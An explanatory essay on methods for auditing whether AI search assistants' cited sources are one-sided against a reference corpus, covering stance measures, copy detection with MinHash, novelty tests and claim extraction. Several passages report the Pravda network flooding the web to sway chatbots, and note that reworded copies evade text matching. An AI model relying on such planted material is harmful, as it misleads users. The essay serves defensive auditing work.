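# What to count when an AI assistant's cited sources are compared with a reference corpus

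## What a citation audit compares

AI assistants that search the web, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, answer questions in prose and link to their sources. A citation audit tests those links. Some auditors check whether a linked page supports the sentence it is attached to, or whether the linked sites are reliable. Others check for one-sidedness by asking whether the sources an assistant selected favour one answer to a disputed question more than the available material does.

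The auditor asks the assistant a question, such as whether a city's new bus lane shortened journeys, and records the sources that the answer cites. These form the *cited set*. The auditor also retrieves material on the same question without the assistant's help, which forms the *reference corpus*. Each item in both collections then receives a *stance* according to whether it supports a stated answer ("journeys became shorter"), opposes it or leaves it open. The *stance mix* of a collection is the share of supporting, opposing and undecided items in it, and the *stance gap* is the difference between the two mixes in percentage points. If 70% of the cited set and 50% of the corpus support the answer, the gap on the supporting side is 20 points. The corpus is needed to interpret the 70%, because most published material on a question may point one way, and an assistant that cited both sides equally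 would then misrepresent it.

The auditor must separately decide what counts as one item. A *document* is one published item at one address, such as an article, a paper or a press release. A *copy cluster* is a group of documents that reproduce the same text, word for word or lightly edited, as when forty newspapers run the same agency report. A *claim* is one checkable statement, worded so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the document. A long article may contain dozens of claims. A *study* is one investigation with its own participants or observations, however many papers report it. A *finding* is one result on one question from one body of data, however many documents repeat it, and one study can yield several findings.

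Sources can also depend on each other without sharing any text. *Dependence* is the degree to which two sources share an origin, so that an error in one tends to appear in the other. The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as a given group of dependent ones. It is close to one for ten articles based on the same press release, and close to ten for articles from ten teams with separate data.

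Suppose that, in the bus lane example, the assistant cites four pages. Three are newspaper sites carrying the same agency report, which supports the answer that journeys became shorter, and the fourth is from a residents' group that disputes it. The stance mix is 75:25 if an auditor counts documents, but 50:50 if the auditor counts each origin once, because the three reprints share an origin. If the reference corpus holds the agency report once and the objection once, the stance gap is 25 points by document and zero by origin. Counting by document can also cause the opposite error. If the corpus is full of reprints and the assistant cites the report once, the assistant will look biased against the supporting side. Spotting reprints takes some work, since real ones differ in headline, length and wording.

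Researchers already calculate stance mixes by document. One question in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a paper on documents planted to tilt an assistant's answers, is whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter. Of the 20 documents that the search ranked highest, 11 were for, 9 against and none neutral, a mix of 55:45:0. The researchers' balancing method called for two documents on each side and one neutral one. The top 50 contained no neutral document either, so they used a third supporting document instead, which made the mix of the selection 60:40:0. This is five points from 55:45, the closest that five documents can get, because small cited sets allow only coarse mixes.

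The published design nearest to this comparison is the one that Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. They fixed a pool of $N$ documents for each question before any search began, and gave each document $i$ a score $Y_i$ between −1 and +1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The direction of the pool is the plain average:

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

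One citation audit compared the average stance score of all documents in a pool with the average for only those that an AI research agent opened. If every score is −1 (opposing), 0 or +1 (supporting), the average equals the supporting share minus the opposing share, so it reduces the mix of stances to one number. On 200 questions from systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies in total, the average for opened documents differed from the pool average by 0.17 on a scale from −1 to +1. Listing the supporting documents first rather than the opposing ones changed the average for opened documents by 0.24, although the pool stayed the same.

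Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a convention of their benchmark. Their framework also allows weights that discount duplicated sources, as long as they are fixed in advance. If each bus-lane reprint gets a weight of one third, the average for the cited set falls from 0.5 to 0. Xiao and colleagues also note that $\theta^*$ describes only the chosen pool, not the whole web or the truth of the matter. The same limit applies to any reference corpus.

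### Audits that count links and domains

Most large audits of commercial assistants count cited web addresses without assessing stance. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. They counted each link once per answer, then grouped the links by domain (the website, regardless of page). On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 links from 3.4 domains, while a page of ordinary search results had 10.3 links from 7.3 domains. Of all the domains collected, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' citations.

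For political leaning they used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The mean was slightly left of zero for every engine, including the two traditional ones, Google (−0.53) and Bing (−1.18). All six AI engines were to the left of Google, but four of them were to the right of Bing. Using a single search engine as the reference corpus is therefore a problem, because the choice of search engine can change which way an AI engine appears to lean.

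The result also describes outlets rather than individual pages, because a domain rating is the same for every page on the site. A left-leaning newspaper can print the case against a left-leaning policy, and Wikipedia, which made up nearly a third of the domain occurrences, has one rating for all its articles. Such a count also doesn't detect reprints. The bus-lane report would count as three links and three domains, each with the rating of the newspaper that ran it. At 4.3 links per answer, one link makes up about 23% of the mix, so a single reprint can distort it a lot.

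Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 real conversations, rather than prepared queries, between users and 12 AI search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, recorded from March to May 2025. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which led to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet by the party registration of the Twitter users who share it. Depending on the provider, left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of the news citations and right-leaning outlets between 0.3% and 1.2%. Nearly all the rest went to centrist outlets.

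The asymmetry is large, but it isn't measured against a reference corpus. Yang compares the providers only with one another, which leaves open whether the models left out right-leaning coverage or whether there was little of it on the subjects people asked about, mostly things like technology, sport and entertainment. The count by outlet also depends on which copy of a news agency's story an assistant links to. Reuters alone accounted for 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations and the Associated Press for another 12.2%, and other outlets reprint both agencies' stories. A link to the agency's own page counts under the agency, while a link to a newspaper that ran the same text counts under the newspaper and takes on its leaning.

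A third group of audits does have a baseline, and measures overlap with the results of an ordinary search engine. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected 11,500 queries and compared Google's ordinary results with Gemini and with AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above those results. They measured Jaccard similarity, the number of links two lists share divided by the number of distinct links across both lists. Average similarity to the ordinary results was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini. On debate questions, which matter most for one-sidedness, the values were 0.24 and 0.11.

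Overlap remains low when domains are compared instead of links. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared domains on 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services, and found that average overlap with Google's top ten ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reported a higher figure for health questions, with AI Overviews citing 44.4% of Google's top five results, but that percentage has only the traditional results in its denominator, so it isn't comparable with a Jaccard value.

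Low overlap shows that the assistant selects different sources, but not which stance, if any, its selection favours. Two lists with no links in common can have the same stance mix, and some evidence suggests that different links often have similar content. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares the concepts that appear in each engine's output, and finds average coverage of 71% to 78% for the AI engines and 78% for ordinary search. Coverage was lower on the queries where the engines agreed least, with a median of 67% for ordinary results and 48% for GPT with a search tool. Even similar concept coverage doesn't establish a similar stance mix, since an article for the bus lane and an article against it will both mention journey times.

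Such a baseline may also not be fully independent of the assistant. In the test by Grossman and colleagues, Gemini searched through Google. The low similarity suggests that sharing a search engine did not lead both to the same sources, but a corpus drawn from the assistant's own search engine may still share the assistant's blind spots, which a comparison between the two can't reveal.

### Audits that count statements

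An auditor can instead split the answer into single statements and label each one. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepTRACE* for answers to 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan site that sets out arguments on contested issues. A language model divided each answer into statements and marked them as for, against or neutral towards the question's implied position. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. Among the "deep research" modes, which search in many steps and write a long report, the rate of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. The rate for Perplexity's ordinary search mode exceeded 83%.

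These rates come closer to measuring one-sidedness than any domain rating does, because they are based on what the answer tells the reader. The threshold is crude, though. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged about 142 statements, and a single dissenting statement was enough for an answer to pass. A short answer that gave only one side would fail even if the evidence pointed that way, and there was no reference corpus to distinguish such an answer from one that left out real disagreement. The questions were also leading ("Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"), so part of the one-sidedness may come from agreement with the user rather than source selection.

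An answer can also make statements that its sources don't support. A language model judged that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's deep research mode had no support in any listed source, though its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. If that figure is even roughly right, the stance of such an answer is almost no guide to the stance of the sources it cites.

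*DeepTRACE* also measures "source necessity", which is the smallest number of sources that would still support every supported statement, divided by the number listed. It was 87.5% for GPT-5's deep research and 5.5% for Perplexity's. Adding a reprint lowers the ratio because it supports nothing that the original doesn't. An independent second study with the same result lowers it just as much, so the measure detects redundancy but can't show whether a source copies another or independently confirms it, which is the distinction that matters to an auditor.

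In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) first counted the domains that AI Overviews and GPT-4o mini with web search cited for 11,000 real Google queries. Then, for 1,100 queries per system, they split the answers into about 17,000 single statements per system and estimated how strongly the text of each cited source implied each statement. A source that scored above the average for its answer counted as over-represented. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above the average, social media and forums 22.1 points below, and documents of under 200 words 17.7 points below.

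So a cited source can contribute almost nothing to the answer. An auditor who counts every cited document equally credits a Reddit thread with as much influence on the answer as an encyclopedia article, which is wrong on these figures. But the figures compare the answer only with the sources it cites. If all five sources support the bus lane, an answer can draw on them evenly and still be as one-sided as they are. Huang and colleagues report that AI Overviews under-use sources with a negative tone by 13.8 points, but tone is a poor measure of stance, since a gloomy article about traffic may well support the claim that the bus lane worked. They also relied on an earlier team's method for the splitting and scoring, and did no human checks of their own.

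### Which sources belong to the cited set

An auditor needs to define which sources count as cited. In *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 50 buying questions, such as "What is the best telemedicine app?", 15 times each to Sonar, Perplexity's search model. Sonar returns a list of sources with every answer, and numbered markers in the text point to some of them. Over the 15 runs, the median question accumulated 21 source hosts (a host is roughly a website) when every returned source counted, and 13 when only those tied to a marker did.

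The definition also changed how stable the sources appeared. For the median question, a single run recovered 88.0% of the hosts seen across 15 runs under the wide definition and 59.5% under the narrow one. Sonar seems to have fetched much the same list each time but pointed to different entries in it. Żatuchin runs a company that sells such audits. The source counts come from one search configuration on shopping questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to disputed questions, though the mechanism probably does.

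Other interfaces have similar layers of sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, finds an average of 5.83 pages linked in the text of an AI Overview and 7.17 in the panel beside it. The panel includes every page linked in the text. In the deep research mode of YouChat, another AI search service, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 66.3% of the listed sources were not cited in the answer. Assistants also visit pages that they do not show. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) finds that the median difference between relevant websites visited and websites cited ranges from zero to five, depending on the model family.

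The narrow definition seems right for an audit of one-sidedness. It limits the cited set to sources that the answer ties to its text, counting each address once per answer. The assistant offers these sources as support, and a reader can check them. An auditor can learn more about how the search went from visited pages, which is why Xiao and colleagues used them, but outsiders rarely get the logs. It makes sense to record the visited pages as well and calculate the stance mix for both sets, because a gap that appears only in the cited set arose after retrieval, when the assistant chose which sources to cite.

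The narrow set is smaller and less stable, so one answer is a poor sample of it. The auditor has to repeat the question and calculate the stance mix of each run before averaging, because pooling all the links first would give a source that appeared once in 15 runs the same weight as one that appeared every time. Some runs will yield no set, as in Zhang and colleagues' collection, where 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. An answer without citations has no stance mix, and an audit that drops such answers without reporting it describes only the answers in which the assistant showed its sources.

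## Documents and their copies

A document count measures exposure well, so an auditor who wants to know how often people encounter a position should include the copies. If forty of the fifty pages about a bus lane carry the same agency report, a reader who opens one at random has an 80% chance of seeing that report. The measure is still rough, because it gives a village weekly the same weight as a national newspaper, and outsiders seldom know how many people read a given page.

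The same count is a poor measure of how many people looked into the matter, since one agency reporter may have written the text on all forty pages. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) points out that journalists' two-source rule counts independent sources rather than publications.

The gap between the two measures depends on the topic. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) gives an extreme case from a standard test of search engines. Assessors had marked 47 web pages as relevant to one topic, but 40 of them were near-copies of a single Wikipedia article, so there were at most eight different texts.

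### How copies arise

Metales and colleagues measured copying in CC-News, a public archive of online news. They drew a random sample of 200,000 English articles, published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019, and searched it for nearly identical articles from different outlets. Their program matched 37,705 articles (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many articles' copies fell outside it.

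The linked articles formed 12,243 groups, of which 7,550 spanned two outlets and only 165 spanned more than ten. Counting each group once reduces the 200,000 articles to about 174,500 items, a drop of 13%. Copies therefore don't inflate the total much in a large, mixed sample of news. But an audit deals with one question at a time, and if an agency ran a popular story on that question, copies can inflate the count much more, as in the Wikipedia case.

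To find out why the texts matched, the researchers sorted 150 of the linked pairs by cause.

| Why the texts match | What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Shared ownership | Titles of one media group used the same article | 40 |
| Syndication | An outlet licensed a column or a story from a non-agency supplier | 22 |
| Press release | Both outlets reproduced the same release or statement | 8 |
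| Aggregation | One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| False match | Different stories shared a login page, paywall notice or template | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, including some unlinked ones, without seeing the drafts. They agreed on all 100 about whether one text depended on the other or both depended on a common source, and on the exact label for 84. Seven of the 16 disagreements involved newspapers in the same group that carried an agency story, a case that fits two rows of the table.

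Wire copy accounts for only 52 of the 123 real matches, so an auditor who searched for agency credits would miss the other 71. Credits are also unreliable for agency stories themselves. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) compared 2,207 domestic news items from five British national newspapers, taken from two separate weeks in 2006, with the agency copy and publicity material available at the time. Thirty per cent of the items repeated copy from agencies or other media almost word for word, and a further 19% relied mainly on such copy. Only 1% carried an agency credit, while 72% had a named journalist's byline.

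At least 19% of the newspaper items came wholly or mainly from press releases and similar publicity material. Another 13% appeared to contain some, but the researchers couldn't find the original. Overall, 60% of the items consisted wholly or mainly of material from news agencies, other media and publicity combined. These figures are old and come from one country, so I wouldn't expect the exact shares to hold today.

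Press releases often reach newspapers through an agency. Of the 259 stories that seemed to rest entirely on publicity material, 47% closely followed agency copy. This may be why only eight of the 150 matched pairs in the CC-News sample were attributed to press releases, since each pair received one label and an agency story drawn from a press release would count as wire copy. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the longer report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues behind the British figures, also describes cases in which journalists used both the agency's version and the original release. Such an article appears to have two sources, although both go back to one press office.

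Copied publicity also directly affects one-sidedness, because the sides of a dispute rarely have equal press offices. Businesses were the source of 38% of the publicity material in the newspaper items, compared with 11% for charities and other non-governmental organisations. If a company and a campaign group disagree and each makes its case once, a document count will tend to favour the company. Health deserves particular attention because 37% of health stories came mainly or wholly from publicity material, more than in any other subject.

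AI assistants sometimes link to a copy even when the original is easy to find. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test in which researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL of each. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. Perplexity Pro still cited syndicated copies of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. The copy an assistant cites may therefore depend on which pages it can reach. An auditor who matches sources by URL would treat the Yahoo page as absent from a reference corpus that holds the USA Today original.

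Some publishers also repeat a message across many pages on purpose. The watchdog group NewsGuard reported in March 2025 on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that spreads false claims. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, according to the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project both believe the network targets AI systems more than human readers. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard found the network's narratives in 33% of chatbot responses. That rate applies to the questions NewsGuard chose, and a chatbot can repeat a narrative without citing any of the network's pages.

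The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. Two cited pages with the same owner may not carry the same text, so an auditor still has to compare them. The reference corpus needs the same check, because a document count would include thirty pages from one network as thirty documents even if they all carried the same text.

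### Finding the copies

Software can find most verbatim and lightly edited copies. The method dates from the 1990s, when Broder, Glassman and colleagues grouped all the documents on the web by how similar their text was (*Syntactic Clustering of the Web*).

One page often has several addresses, for instance one with a tracking code at the end or one for a separate mobile version, and the auditor should first reduce these to one document. The auditor should then remove text that a site repeats on many pages, such as menus, login prompts and disclaimers. Such text caused all 27 false matches in the CC-News pairs. When Metales and colleagues deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, the program still linked 119 of the 150 pairs, and 116 of those were real copies. The share of correct links rose from 82% to 97%, but the program no longer linked seven of the real copies.

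The program then cuts each text into overlapping sequences of five words. Take the sentence "The new bus lane cut average journey times by four minutes". Its eleven words give seven sequences, beginning with "the new bus lane cut" and "new bus lane cut average". Suppose that a reprint adds "council figures show" at the end. The reprint has ten sequences, including all seven from the original. The similarity of the two texts is the Jaccard similarity already used above for lists of links, now applied to the sets of sequences $A$ and $B$:

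$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7$$

Changing a word in the middle of a sentence lowers the similarity more than adding one at the end. If the reprint instead replaces "average" with "typical", the five sequences that contain the word change. Two of the original seven remain, the two texts have twelve distinct sequences between them, and the similarity falls to 0.17. In a 300-word article, the same edit would leave 291 of 296 sequences unchanged and a similarity of 0.97.

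Metales and colleagues counted two articles as near-copies if their similarity was at least 0.6. Two texts of equal length reach this threshold when they share three-quarters of their five-word sequences. Changing any word in a sequence breaks the match, so if an editor replaces a fraction $p$ of the words at random, about $(1-p)^5$ of the sequences remain. This drops below three-quarters when $p$ reaches 5.6%, or about one word in eighteen. The method can therefore still match an article after its headline is changed or its ending is shortened, but not after a thorough rewrite.

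The researchers compared only the first 2,000 characters of each article, but the length made little difference. With the first 1,000 characters, 18.5% of articles were linked, and with the full text, 19.4% were. Matching on either the first or the last 2,000 characters raised the share to 20.0%, because some newspapers put their own opening above the agency copy, but it also falsely linked articles that end with the same disclaimer. Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse (2013) studied syndicated stories with local headlines, captions and extra local paragraphs. They improved detection by giving more weight to phrases that are rare in the rest of the collection than to stock phrases.

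An audit with 300 pages has 44,850 pairs, and a computer can calculate every similarity exactly. Larger collections need a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each document. The smallest number across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences, and both documents keep it only if it comes from a shared one. The chance that the two kept numbers agree is therefore the Jaccard similarity itself:

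$$P\big(\min h(A) = \min h(B)\big) = J(A,B)$$

The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of agreements as its estimate. Metales and colleagues used 64, so the reprint with a similarity of 0.7 would agree with its original on about 45 of them. At the threshold of 0.6, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 64}$, or about 0.06, so whether the program links a borderline pair depends partly on chance.

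Even short lists of numbers are too many to compare when 200,000 articles form 20 billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of the comparisons. It splits each document's 64 numbers into bands, say sixteen bands of four, and considers a pair only if the two documents agree on every number in at least one band. With that split, the chance that a pair becomes a candidate is

$$1 - (1 - J^4)^{16}$$

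This comes to 89% at a similarity of 0.6 and almost 100% at 0.8, but only 12% at 0.3 and less than 0.2% at 0.1. The program can then check only the candidates against the threshold.

Finally it joins the pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C are not alike. For example, an agency might update a story of eight equally long paragraphs through the day, each time replacing the two oldest with two new ones. Consecutive versions share six of ten distinct paragraphs, a similarity of about 0.6. The first and third versions share four of twelve (0.33), and the first and fifth share none. All five still go into one cluster, although the first may report a council's claim about a bus lane and the fifth the residents' rebuttal.

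Such chains were uncommon in the CC-News sample. Among 4,974 clusters of three or more articles, 5% contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6, and none contained a pair below 0.3. In these clusters, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one. An auditor can rule out long chains by requiring every member to match the earliest article. Either way, the auditor should read the least similar members before giving the whole cluster one stance. The threshold matters less, since moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the share of articles in clusters from 19.9% to 17.4%.

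### What text matching misses

Metales and colleagues tested the program on copies they made from 200 articles. For one set, they imitated how newspapers edit agency stories by removing the dateline, credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. For another set, they asked phi4, a language model, to retell each article as a different newspaper would while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of these 200 versions to their originals, and none of those by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

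Missing 8% of edited reprints is tolerable for a count. If an agency report has ten edited reprints and the program has an 8% chance of missing each one, the eleven documents count as about 1.8 units on average, assuming that each missed copy counts as a separate unit. Ten machine rewrites would still count as ten extra units. The 18.9% figure comes from news of 2017 to 2019, before rewriting by language model was cheap and common, so text matching probably misses a larger share of today's copying. A network like Pravda could avoid detection entirely by rewording each article.

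The researchers also built a test that ignores wording and looks for new names and figures. A rewrite usually keeps the people, places, dates and amounts of the original, whereas a reporter who did separate work tends to bring in others. If $E(o)$ is the set of such items in the earlier report, together with its quotations, and $E(r)$ the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

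A later report's novelty is the share of its items that are missing from the earlier report. Suppose an agency report on a bus lane names the council, the mayor, Route 12 and a saving of four minutes. A rewrite with only those four items has a novelty of 0. A reporter who rode the bus might mention the council and Route 12 but add a driver's name, a street and a saving of seven minutes. Three of those five items are new, so the novelty is 0.6. The test flags a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

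It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, 81% of those by Llama 3.2 and 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to add three or four invented details to each article, its detection rate for phi4 fell to 74%. The researchers labelled the independent pairs themselves, so the low false-positive rate calls for some caution.

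The test misses most reworkings by journalists. It flagged 11 (17%) of the 63 pairs in which human writers had drawn on the same source. A journalist who reworks a press release usually adds a few names and numbers, and the median novelty of these articles was 0.57, close to the 0.68 of independent reports. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would flag 30% of the reworked pairs, but also five of the 100 independent pairs.

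Plain text overlap was a better guide for these pairs, even though all of them were far below the threshold for near-copies. Given one same-source pair and one independent pair, the five-word measure ranked the same-source pair as more similar about 90% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% for the tests based on names and figures. Some journalists keep long passages of the original, so it makes sense to search articles on the same event for long shared passages and to read those articles by hand. Metales and colleagues also suggest checking agency credits, ownership, publication times and shared errors.

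An auditor shouldn't merge everything these checks turn up. Two reports can contain the same names and figures even though the minister confirms a claim in one and denies it in the other. Lewis and colleagues describe a Daily Mail article on new guidelines for salt in food that took its basic facts from an agency report but added contrary research and criticism from health campaigners. That article isn't a copy, and an auditor shouldn't assign it the agency report's stance. How much an article like this adds is a separate question from whether it belongs in a copy cluster.

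### Why grouping by event goes wrong

An auditor who groups all articles about the same event to catch the missed reworkings will also merge independent reports with copies. Suppose two newspapers independently measure bus journey times, and one finds shorter journeys while the other finds no change. Grouping by event would turn their reports into one unit with two stances, hiding the disagreement the audit was meant to measure.

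Metales and colleagues selected 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event but shared little text, and two of them agreed on the label for 225. Of these, 100 were independent reports, 63 came from the same source, 40 were about different events, and 22 were unclear. Merging all of these pairs would have wrongly joined 100 independent pairs to catch 63 dependent ones. The selection left out near-copies, so these proportions don't describe news in general, but the pairs do resemble those an auditor has left after text matching.

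Software that compares meaning instead of wording has a similar weakness. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar content get similar lists. Depending on the model, the median similarity to the original was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports of the same event. The best of these models still ranked a rewrite above an independent report 97% of the time on the 100 independent pairs. That model can help pick out candidates for reading, but a threshold for merging articles automatically has to fall in the narrow gap between the typical scores of rewrites and independent reports.

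### Duplicates in search evaluation

People who test search engines ran into the same counting problem decades ago. In the usual test, assessors label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query, and the search engine gets credit for each relevant document it returns. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* points out that the common scores assume assessors can judge each document in isolation. Ten copies of one relevant page therefore count as ten successes. A citation audit has the same problem if it labels the stance of each document separately.

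Bernstein and Zobel measured the effect in *Redundant documents and search effectiveness* (2005). In results that research groups had submitted to a 2004 competition at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, they found that 16.6% of relevant documents were redundant. They also proposed a novelty principle, under which an otherwise relevant document counts as irrelevant if the user has already seen a near-copy higher in the results.

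Bernstein and Zobel measured how duplicates affect mean average precision, a score that is higher when search engines place relevant documents near the top. The score fell by 20.2% when they treated duplicates as irrelevant and rose by 16.0% when they removed duplicates from the results, according to *Novelty & Diversity* (2014), lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

Fifteen years later the usual practice had not changed. Fröbe, Bittner and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Content-Equivalent Near-Duplicates on the Evaluation of Search Engines*, repeated the analysis on a wider range of TREC competitions. Leaving in duplicates inflated the scores and penalised teams whose engines filtered them out. In the worst cases, filtering would have lowered an engine's ranking by 8 to 53 places. A citation audit that counts documents can likewise penalise an assistant for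 citing a much-reprinted report only once.

The *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) describes a later approach to the problem that suits audits. The competition's organisers gave all passages in a near-duplicate cluster a single identifier during judging, so assessors saw only one passage from each cluster. Afterwards they could either remove the duplicates from the search results before evaluating them, or leave the results unchanged and copy the assessor's label to every passage in the cluster. The organisers warn that copying can generate a very large number of labels from one large cluster.

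### Counting each cluster once

An auditor can use the same device by combining the cited set with the reference corpus, finding the clusters of copies, and giving each cluster one identifier. A document without copies forms its own cluster. Each cluster counts once in the cited set, however many of its copies the assistant cites, and once in the reference corpus. The Yahoo News copy of the USA Today article then matches the original, whichever of the two the auditor retrieved.

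The clustering should cover the cited set and the corpus together, because the text that links two edited versions of a story may be present in only one collection. Separate clustering could then give the same story one identifier in the cited set and two in the corpus.

Applying the rule to only the citations or only the corpus can be worse than not applying it at all. Suppose the reference corpus on the bus lane has 60 documents: 40 copies of a supporting agency report, 8 other supporting articles and 12 opposing ones. The last 20 include no copies. By document, 80% of the corpus supports the claim that journeys became shorter. By cluster, the supporting share is 9 of 21, or 43%. The assistant cites two reprints of the agency report and two of the opposing articles, so its supporting share is 50% by document and 33% by cluster. The table gives the stance gap on the supporting side, in percentage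 points, for each combination of counting methods.

| | Corpus by document | Corpus by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cited set by document | −30 | +7 |
| Cited set by cluster | −47 | −10 |

With copies removed from both the cited set and the corpus, the assistant's share is 33%, 10 points below the corpus's 43%. Three units can't get any closer, since the only possible shares are 0, 33, 67 and 100%. Removing copies only from the corpus makes the assistant look tilted towards the bus lane, while removing them only from the cited set makes it look heavily tilted against the bus lane.

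Counting each cluster of copies once doesn't remove every advantage of a widely copied story, because copies also make the story more likely to enter the corpus. If a search finds each document with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it will find at least one of 40 copies 98.5% of the time, but an article without copies only 10% of the time. The assistant's own search may favour copied stories for the same reason. Building the corpus from several searches with different wording reduces the problem, since it gives articles without copies more chances to appear.

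In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. An auditor can't assign a page to a cluster without its text, and guessing from the headline in the URL risks grouping different articles about the same event. It is safer to leave broken links out of the stance mix and report how many there were.

The auditor should also record the number of documents in each cluster. Readers can then still use the document count for questions about exposure, and they can check whether one large cluster explains the difference between the two results.

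## Claims extracted from documents

Even after merging copies, an auditor who counts documents assigns each one a single stance, but many documents contain arguments on both sides. A report on a bus lane may give the council's figures and then a resident's complaint. Labelling the whole report as supporting the lane leaves the complaint out of the audit, and labelling it as undecided leaves out both.

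The cited documents can also match the reference corpus in stance but omit some of its arguments. Suppose an assistant cites two articles that support the bus lane and two that oppose it, and the corpus is also evenly divided, so the stance gap is zero. Several documents in the corpus argue that car journeys became longer, but none of the four cited articles mentions cars. The auditor has to list the claims in both collections to find that omission.

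With such a list, the auditor can calculate the stance mix as before, using claims as the items. The auditor can also measure coverage, the share of the corpus's claims on each side that the cited documents contain. Suppose the corpus has five distinct supporting claims and five opposing ones, and the cited articles contain four of the supporting claims and one of the opposing claims. Coverage is then 80% for the supporting side and 20% for the opposing side. Supporting claims make up 80% of the claims in the cited articles and 50% of those in the corpus, so the stance gap by claim is 30 points, even though two of the articles are on each side.

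### From a news paragraph to a list of claims

This invented paragraph comes from a newspaper of May 2026:

> Mill Street's bus lane opened a year ago. It has cut average bus journeys by four minutes and made services more punctual, the council said on Tuesday. Its report put the gain at nine minutes in the morning rush hour. Dana Ruiz, who chairs a residents' group, said her evening bus was slower than before. Other cities should take note.

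The stated answer is again "journeys became shorter". An auditor can extract the claims by hand or with software. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that prompts a language model to select checkable sentences, clear up ambiguities and split what remains into claims. They tested it on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, not on news.

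**Selecting sentences.** The last sentence of the paragraph is a recommendation, which nobody can check, so the auditor drops it. The other four contain something checkable. It can be hard to tell which sentences are checkable. When three people labelled the 6,490 sentences in the Copilot answers, their agreement in the first practice round was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It reached 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements. Claimify's choice matched the final human label for 91.8% of the sentences tested.

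The selection rule in Claimify, a fact-checking tool, removes predictions as well as opinions. From a sentence about threatened organisms, it kept the threats and dropped the warning that the organisms might not survive much longer without conservation. In an audit, this could undercount one side's claims in a dispute, since opponents of a new scheme often argue from what they expect to happen. The auditor can keep such a prediction in checkable form by recording who holds it, for example "The residents' group expects the lane to close shops".

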